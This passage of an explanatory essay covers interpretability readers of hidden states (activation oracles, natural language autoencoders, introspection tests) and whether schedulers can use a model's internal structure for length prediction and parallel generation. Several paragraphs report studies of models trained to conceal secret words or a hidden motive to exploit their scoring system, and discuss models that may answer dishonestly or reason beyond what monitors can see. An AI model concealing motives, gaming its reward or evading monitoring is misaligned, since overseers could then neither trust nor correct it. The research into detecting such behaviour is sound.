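
These examples directly train an oracle to answer correctly, which reconstruction does not. But they exist only where researchers already know the answer, and no one has a list of correct answers about a model's plans. The oracle therefore has to generalise from questions about film reviews to the questions researchers want answered.

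The oracle can sometimes identify a secret that a model does not state. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used hidden states. When models followed a secret instruction given in encoded form, the corresponding scores were 59% and 52%. But for one of the three kinds of secret tested, a method that used no hidden states did better.

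An oracle might also reconstruct the prompt from the hidden states and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. Karvonen and colleagues addressed it by training models on biographies of 100 fictional people. They then gave the models a prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for Maria's favourite food. The prompt doesn't contain the answer and the oracle had never seen the biographies, so an oracle that could only recover the prompt would have had to guess. The oracle was right only about 14% of the time on open models and 35% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, compared with about 5% on an untrained copy of an open model.

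Anthropic's test of NLAs on hidden motives lacks that safeguard. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this. Without access to the training data, AI investigators found the motive 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. But this NLA began as a copy of the trained model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of those flaws. Part of what it wrote may have come from its weights rather than from the hidden state.

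A question can also suggest its own answer to the oracle. If someone asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, "yes" is a plausible guess, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted does so without that cue. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%, and the oracles sometimes produced confident but made-up explanations. Karvonen and colleagues also report that their oracle often guessed wrong and did not learn to express uncertainty.

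### Asking the model about its own states

Both kinds of reader need extra training. A simpler approach is to ask the model itself. In this kind of experiment, researchers add a vector for some concept to a model's hidden states and test whether the model can detect it. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published by Anthropic in October 2025, found that models can sometimes report the change and describe the concept.

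That is a surprising ability, since ordinary text contains nothing like an injected vector. But a vector for "bread" also makes a model more likely to write "bread", whether or not the model has detected anything. Gemma 2 2B, for example, began lines with "around" after Jacopin injected that word. To be convincing, a model would have to mention the interference before naming the concept, and report no interference when nobody had injected anything. Even then, detecting a strong artificial disturbance is different from accurately describing a plan the model formed itself. When Claude named French as the language of a passage but kept writing in Spanish, its answer was wrong about the language that determined its text.

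Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for using an NLA rather than asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether the conversation was a test. A model that answers afterwards can reread everything and reach a conclusion it hadn't reached at the time, while the verbalizer receives only a single hidden state. The model might also answer dishonestly. Training rewards the verbalizer for including whatever helps to rebuild the state, so it may report things that the model would conceal. They offer both reasons as arguments and haven't tested whether the verbalizer would describe a deceptive model's states honestly.

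### Cost and demand

In May 2026, the compute NLAs needed was a serious obstacle to using them routinely. An NLA generates several hundred tokens to describe each hidden state, so running it on every token was impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. For Gemma-3-27B's NLA, the joint training alone took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

Demand for such tools has still grown. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's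 written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor hidden states directly.

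## Why a scheduler outside the model may not reach this structure

A natural language autoencoder is too slow to guide an external scheduler, which may have to make decisions many times a second. Two kinds of scheduler would benefit from knowing what a model is about to write.

A splitter divides one answer into parts and has the model write them at the same time. Four independent paragraphs of 100 tokens each take about 400 steps when written one after another but only about 100 when written in parallel, and the hardware can often run the extra streams. The splitter has to identify which parts don't depend on each other.

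A queue scheduler decides which of many users' requests to advance next on shared machines. Suppose three requests arrive together, needing 500, 50 and 50 tokens, and the machine works on one at a time. In that order they finish after 500, 550 and 600 steps, an average of 550. With the short ones first, they finish after 50, 100 and 600 steps, an average of 250. To put the short ones first, the queue scheduler needs each answer's length before the model has written it.

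The argument that neither scheduler can reach the model's internal structure has four premises:

1. The model holds structure that would help the scheduler decide.
2. Only tokens leave the model.
3. The tokens emitted before the decision don't reveal that structure.
4. Nobody can read the structure from hidden states without a reader fitted to the model.

Therefore, the scheduler can't use the structure.

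If the scheduler sees only the model's tokens, and those tokens reveal nothing about the structure inside, it follows almost immediately that the scheduler can't reach that structure. The need for a fitted reader matters only if the scheduler has access to hidden states. The argument also omits the user's prompt, which the scheduler can see and which can reveal a lot about the answer.

### Does a model know where its answer could split?

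Written reasoning often contains parts that could run in parallel. In *Multiverse*, Yang, An and colleagues (2025) examined reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and found such parts in over 98% of them, at about seven places each. In one trace, the model works out how many times each prime number divides 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The count for 2 is 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 18 and the count for 3 is 6 + 2 = 8, and neither calculation depends on the other. About four-fifths of the branches were like this, with every branch contributing to the result. In most of the others, the model tried several approaches, some of which led nowhere.

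These figures describe finished text, and anyone can find the branches by reading it. They don't show that the model had any information about a split before it wrote the branches, and the argument depends on that.

Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a description of the parallel structures they could use. The models wrote such structures explicitly about 90% less often than they produced them implicitly. The researchers also trained a small two-layer network on hidden states from three open models to pick out the tokens just before a parallel block begins, but it did about as well as random guessing. The researchers conclude that models generate parallel structure unconsciously, from patterns in their training text.

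The probe gives only weak support for that conclusion. It read only the final layer, where the hidden state mostly encodes the next token, and it had no positive control. The labels also required an exact position, so a model that encoded the coming split ten tokens early, or when it first read the problem, would have counted as a failure.

The choice of layer may not explain a failure this complete, though. Studies of answer length disagree about how much layer choice matters. *Don't Stop Me Now* (Shahout, Malach and colleagues, 2024) found that layers 10 to 15 of 32 gave the most accurate predictions in a Llama 3 model. But *LEAP* (Yan, Zhong and Li, 2026) reached a rank correlation of 0.916 with a single late layer of Qwen3-8B, and adding every other layer raised it only to 0.920. Nobody knows whether information about splits would be spread across layers as widely as information about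 length.

Yang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite 1,000 reasoning traces so that tags marked the independent branches, and then trained Qwen2.5-32B on them for three hours. The trained model wrote its own tags and solved 53.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, a maths competition, compared with 54.6% for a version trained on the same data without tags. If so little training is enough, the original model may already have had most of what it needed to mark the branches, though this evidence is indirect.

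However, the model could also have simply learned from the examples to write a short list of subtasks and keep them separate, which requires no earlier information about where the text would have split. The trained model also used its new ability sparingly. On four test sets it produced only 15–18% more tokens than it took sequential steps, although nearly every ordinary trace had several places to branch.

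For the splitter, it is still unclear whether the model holds the useful structure before it starts writing. The evidence is much stronger for the queue scheduler, because probes can predict an answer's length from the prompt's hidden states.

### Reading the length of an answer before it exists

A probe that works out the length itself, from hidden states that only describe the question, is as useful for ordering requests as one that reads out a length the model uses. The usual objection to probing, that a probe may compute an answer the model never had, therefore doesn't apply to scheduling.

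Most queue schedulers can also access more than the model's output tokens. The company running the model runs its scheduler on the same machines, so the scheduler can read any hidden state. The limit to tokens applies to customers who use the company's public interface.

Shahout and colleagues used this access in a system called TRAIL. After each token, TRAIL passes the hidden state from layer 11 to a small network that estimates how many tokens remain. The network has 2.1 million weights, so it adds about 0.03% to the computation of an 8-billion-weight model. The scheduler favours requests with the fewest estimated tokens remaining. It interrupts requests only in their early stages, because a paused request keeps its key-value cache in memory and the cache grows with every token.

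On Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, TRAIL cut average waiting time by a factor of 1.66 to 2.01 compared with a standard system that serves requests in order of arrival. Its average error in predicting length was also 2.66 times lower than that of BERT, a model that read only the text of the prompt. The second comparison favors TRAIL, because its refined predictions used states computed during the answer, while BERT had to predict the length in advance.

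LEAP makes a fairer comparison possible, because it predicts the length once, from the hidden state h at the last token of the prompt:

predicted length = (w · h + b)²

Here w is a list of 4,096 numbers and b is a single number. Yan and colleagues fitted them on 2,880 requests. They fitted the square root of the length because a few very long answers would dominate a fit to the length itself, and a logarithm would blur the differences between long answers. As the model writes, the scheduler estimates the remaining length by subtracting the tokens already written from the predicted length.

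Across three models and three sets of requests, the rank correlation between predicted and true lengths was 0.78 to 0.96. It was 0.62 to 0.88 for predictors that read only the prompt's text, including LTR, a separate small model trained to rank requests by length. The table compares the systems on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The delay is a request's total time divided by the number of tokens in its answer.

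| How the scheduler orders requests | Rank correlation with true length (Qwen3-8B) | Average delay per token |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | – | 251 ms |
| TRAIL, from hidden states | 0.72 | 107 ms |
| LTR, from the prompt's text | 0.73 | 76 ms |
| LEAP, from one hidden state | 0.90 | 64 ms |

LEAP clearly predicts length better than LTR, but LTR achieves 94% of LEAP's reduction in delay without access to the model's hidden states. Some of the remaining 6% may come from hardware use rather than better predictions, since LEAP runs on a CPU while LTR takes time on the language model's GPU. So for queue scheduling, the claim that the available text doesn't reveal the structure is mostly wrong. The prompt reveals most of what the scheduler needs, so it can decide before the model generates any output.

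Access to hidden states doesn't guarantee a good prediction. TRAIL ranked these requests no better than LTR, and EGTP, another system that reads hidden states, reached a correlation of only 0.14. More accurate predictions can also make the service slower. When Yan and colleagues updated LEAP's predictions during the answer, the error fell by 8% on ShareGPT, but the average response took 9% longer because rereading the states used more time than the better order saved.

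Needing a fitted reader is a small obstacle in this case, because LEAP's reader has only 4,097 numbers and takes up 16 kilobytes. But the reader must suit the requests as well as the model. After training on one collection of chatbot conversations, its correlation on requests in languages other than English was 0.50. The correlation rose to 0.82 when the system adjusted w and b after every eight finished requests.

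Length is an unusually easy property to learn, because every finished request provides its own correct label. A finished couplet doesn't come with a label for what the model had planned at the line break, and a finished answer doesn't show which of its paragraphs the model could have written separately. Someone has to supply those labels, and the trained reader will be only as good as the labels. LEAP therefore shows that access and a trained reader can be enough, but not that they would be enough for a splitter.

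### Asking the model to write its plan down

A splitter can also prompt the model for useful tokens. *Skeleton-of-Thought* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2023) first prompts a model for an outline of three to ten points, each only a few words long. A program extracts the points and sends each one back to the model with the question and the whole outline, asking it to expand only that point. These requests run at the same time, and the program joins the results. The method works through a public interface, without access to hidden states.

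The method more than doubled the speed of 8 of the 12 models tested, with a maximum speed-up of 2.39 times. An AI judge rated the answers at least as good as ordinary ones in about 60% of cases. The answers were good on general knowledge but poor on maths, coding and writing, where later parts need the details of earlier ones. They also tended to be less coherent, since no stream could refer to what the others had written. To screen out unsuitable questions, Ning and colleagues added a step in which GPT-4 or a small trained classifier reads the question and decides whether to split the answer, and the prompt alone is again enough for a useful decision.

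The outline gives the splitter something to work with, but it needn't match a plan the model already had. Every stream follows the outline in its prompt, so the outline will describe the answer whether or not the model had a plan before writing it. The answers also covered more aspects of the question and were less coherent than the same models' normal answers, which suggests that asking for an outline partly changes what the model writes. If the new plan works, the splitter may not need the original one, but this doesn't show that the splitter can reach the hidden structure.

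A model can also learn to mark the splits itself. *APAR* (2024) trains models to emit control tokens that start parallel streams, using lists and paragraphs in the training text as examples of where to split. Jin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Keep a Promise*, present a more flexible system called PASTA. Suppose the question asks for the length of a line segment drawn on a grid:

1. The model writes a tag that promises a passage on the coordinates, with a rough estimate of its length in tokens. The program starts a second stream to write that passage.
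2. The main stream carries on without seeing the passage. It promises another one, on the distance formula, and the program starts a third stream.
3. The main stream writes a tag that tells the program to wait. Once both passages are finished, it continues with both in view and calculates the answer.

To teach Gemma 7B this behaviour, Jin and colleagues had a Gemini model add tags to about 87,000 existing answers and trained on those. Then they had the new model write ten versions of each answer and trained it to prefer the version with the best score:

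score = speedup + λ × quality

Varying λ produced a range of models. The fastest was 1.93 times as fast as ordinary generation, and a judge preferred its answers 42.9% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The slowest was 1.21 times as fast, and the judge preferred its answers 52.3% of the time. At a speedup of about 1.6, PASTA lost about 5 points of quality, compared with about 9 for APAR and 12 for Skeleton-of-Thought.

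PASTA's model estimates the length of a passage before writing it. The main stream has to number its tokens as if the passage were already in place, so a bad estimate leaves gaps or overlaps in the numbering. Using the model's own estimates worked as well as using the true lengths. However, the stream that writes the passage starts from text that includes the estimate, so the model may simply be writing to match the estimate. The tags for independent passages raise a similar doubt, because training rewarded speed and the model may have learned to write answers that are easier to divide.

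Jin (2026), in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, gives the most explicit case for having the model direct the scheduler. Ordinary generation treats every token as depending on all the tokens before it, but a scheduler deciding where to split the text needs to know whether one passage depends on the *content* of another. Jin argues that no analysis of a model's architecture or generating procedure can recover this. That seems right, because the same architecture writes both lists of unrelated facts and proofs. But the information doesn't have to come from the model itself. The Gemini model that prepared PASTA's training data found the independent passages by reading finished text. The main difficulty for an outside reader is timing, because the scheduler has to decide where to split before the text exists.

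Jin also applies the idea to memory. In a system called Thinking in Place, the model labels each step of its reasoning with one of a few slots. When it reuses a slot, the program deletes the older step from the key-value cache. On the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems, this cut the cache by 59% and 54%, while accuracy rose by 6.4 and 2.1 points. A model trained this way can evidently provide a good deal of information about what it will need. But its labels also determine what it can use, because it no longer has access to a step once the program deletes it.

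The programs that carry out these commands also use hidden states, in a sense, without reading them. When the parallel branches in Multiverse finish, the program joins their key-value caches, and the model continues from the combined cache. The program needs no probe because it only has to track which numbers belong to which branch, and the model's own attention heads extract the information. A splitter that works through a public interface can't join caches, so it has to pass everything between streams as text.

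### Moving the coordination inside

The branches in these systems can't read one another until they join, so two of them may repeat or contradict each other. To solve this, *Parallel Decoder Transformer* (Robbins, 2026) proposes a model whose parallel streams coordinate internally.

The July 2026 version of the design starts from Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. All three streams share the lower 24 layers, which stay fixed. Each stream has its own copy of the upper 12 layers and writes its own section. A planner reads the source material and produces an outline of eight vectors for each stream. The outline stays in a plan memory that the stream's upper layers can attend to at every token, so it works like a second prompt that never appears as text.

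The streams also exchange notes. After every block of 32 tokens, each stream picks one of 256 codes from each of four lists, which makes a note of 4 × 8 = 32 bits. The other streams can read it one block later. The block's text could carry up to about 550 bits, so a note holds much less information than the text. Any advantage the notes have must come from what the streams learn to put in them during training. The notes are deliberately small to make it easier to measure what passes between the streams. Robbins discusses Hogwild! Inference as an alternative, in which parallel copies of a model share one cache and can read each other's work as they write.

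Robbins set out in advance what would count as success, including these tests:

- With a correct plan supplied from outside, each stream must state at least 90% of the facts assigned to it and no more than 10% of the facts that belong only to other streams.
- When two streams swap plans, the facts must move with the plans. If they stay put, the streams have learned fixed roles or are ignoring the plan memory.
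- Removing the notes must do more harm to words that depend on another stream's text than to other words.
- Streams that can read other streams' notes must do better than streams of the same size that can read only their own.

These are good tests, and they would distinguish a failure of the planner from a failure of the notes. Robbins has built the parts and checked that they run, but reports no results yet on quality, coordination or speed.

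The December 2025 version reported 77.8% precision and 4.9% recall for its check on which plan items a stream had covered. If the streams had covered 1,000 items, the check would have found 49 of them and wrongly flagged about 14 others. A program couldn't use this check to divide up work, because it would treat nearly all the finished items as still to do. The design shows what internal coordination might look like, but so far it provides no evidence that internal coordination is necessary or works better than external coordination.

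### Is there one place to read from?

A scheduler would be much easier to connect to a model if the model kept its working information in one common form that many later computations use. A single tool for reading that form might then serve many purposes. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests for such a common interface.

In the experiment, a model reads some text, such as a description of a few relations between people, and its hidden state is saved. The question is chosen only afterwards, so the saved state can't contain it. The question might query a relation, invert it or combine two relations. The next step is to record the model's probabilities for each possible question and try to reproduce them from a compressed version of the state. The "shared" design uses one compressed code for every question. The alternatives use a separate code for each kind of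 question, a mixture of shared and separate codes, or a code spread over many components.

The researchers scored each design by description length, the length needed to encode the model's responses plus a penalty for the design's own complexity, so lower is better. The shared design scored best, with 1.292 against 1.508 for the runner-up on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.187 against 1.481 on Llama-3-8B. The model also seems to use the shared code. Blocking the paths that matched it removed 75% of the effect of a swapped state, compared with 15% for similar paths chosen as a control.

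This is evidence for some shared machinery, but it has two weaknesses. The four codes reproduced the model's responses about equally well, so the case for the shared one rests on its simplicity. None of them reproduced the responses closely. For the shared code on Qwen, the average distance between the original and reproduced probabilities was about 0.34, on a measure whose maximum is 0.69 or 1, depending on the units. All four codes therefore miss a good deal of what the model does with its state.

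Ma and colleagues also tried the method on 16 small networks whose internal design they knew. It classified 14 correctly, but it misclassified one of the 12 networks without a shared interface as having one. That error rate of 8.3% is above their 5% limit, though a single mistake among 12 networks is enough to exceed it. They limit their claim to the operations they tested, which involve relations, simple programs and proofs. None of these concerns the length of an answer or which of its parts are independent. A scheduler would still need a fitted reader to use a shared interface, though one reader might then work in more cases.

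### The strongest version of the argument

A scheduler run by the model's operator can have access to the hidden states, and LEAP reads a useful property from them with about 4,000 numbers, so the original conclusion that an outside scheduler can't use the model's internal structure is too strong. A scheduler without that access can often work from the prompt, ask the model for an outline, or run a model trained to mark its own splits.

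It is also hard to find a case where the argument applies and the scheduler loses much. The best evidence of hidden plans involves words like "rabbit", which the model plans at a line break. A reader can't get that word from the text in advance, but neither scheduler has any use for it. Length is useful, but a scheduler can mostly predict it from the prompt. A splitter would benefit greatly from knowing which parts of an answer will depend on each other, but no experiment has found this information in a model's hidden states before the model writes those parts.

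A more defensible version of the argument makes a conditional claim about a particular kind of scheduler:

1. Suppose a model's hidden states contain information about its unwritten answer that neither the prompt nor the text so far reveals, and that this information bears on how to schedule the work.
2. Suppose the scheduler has neither the hidden states nor the weights to recompute them.
3. Suppose also that nobody has trained or asked the model to write the information down.

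Such a scheduler will then make some worse decisions than one with a good reader of the hidden states, and the gap depends on how much the text leaves out. For ordering requests, the comparison on ShareGPT suggests the gap is at most about 12 milliseconds per token, the difference between LTR's 76 and LEAP's 64. For splitting answers, nobody has yet compared a reader of hidden states with an equally well-trained reader of the text.
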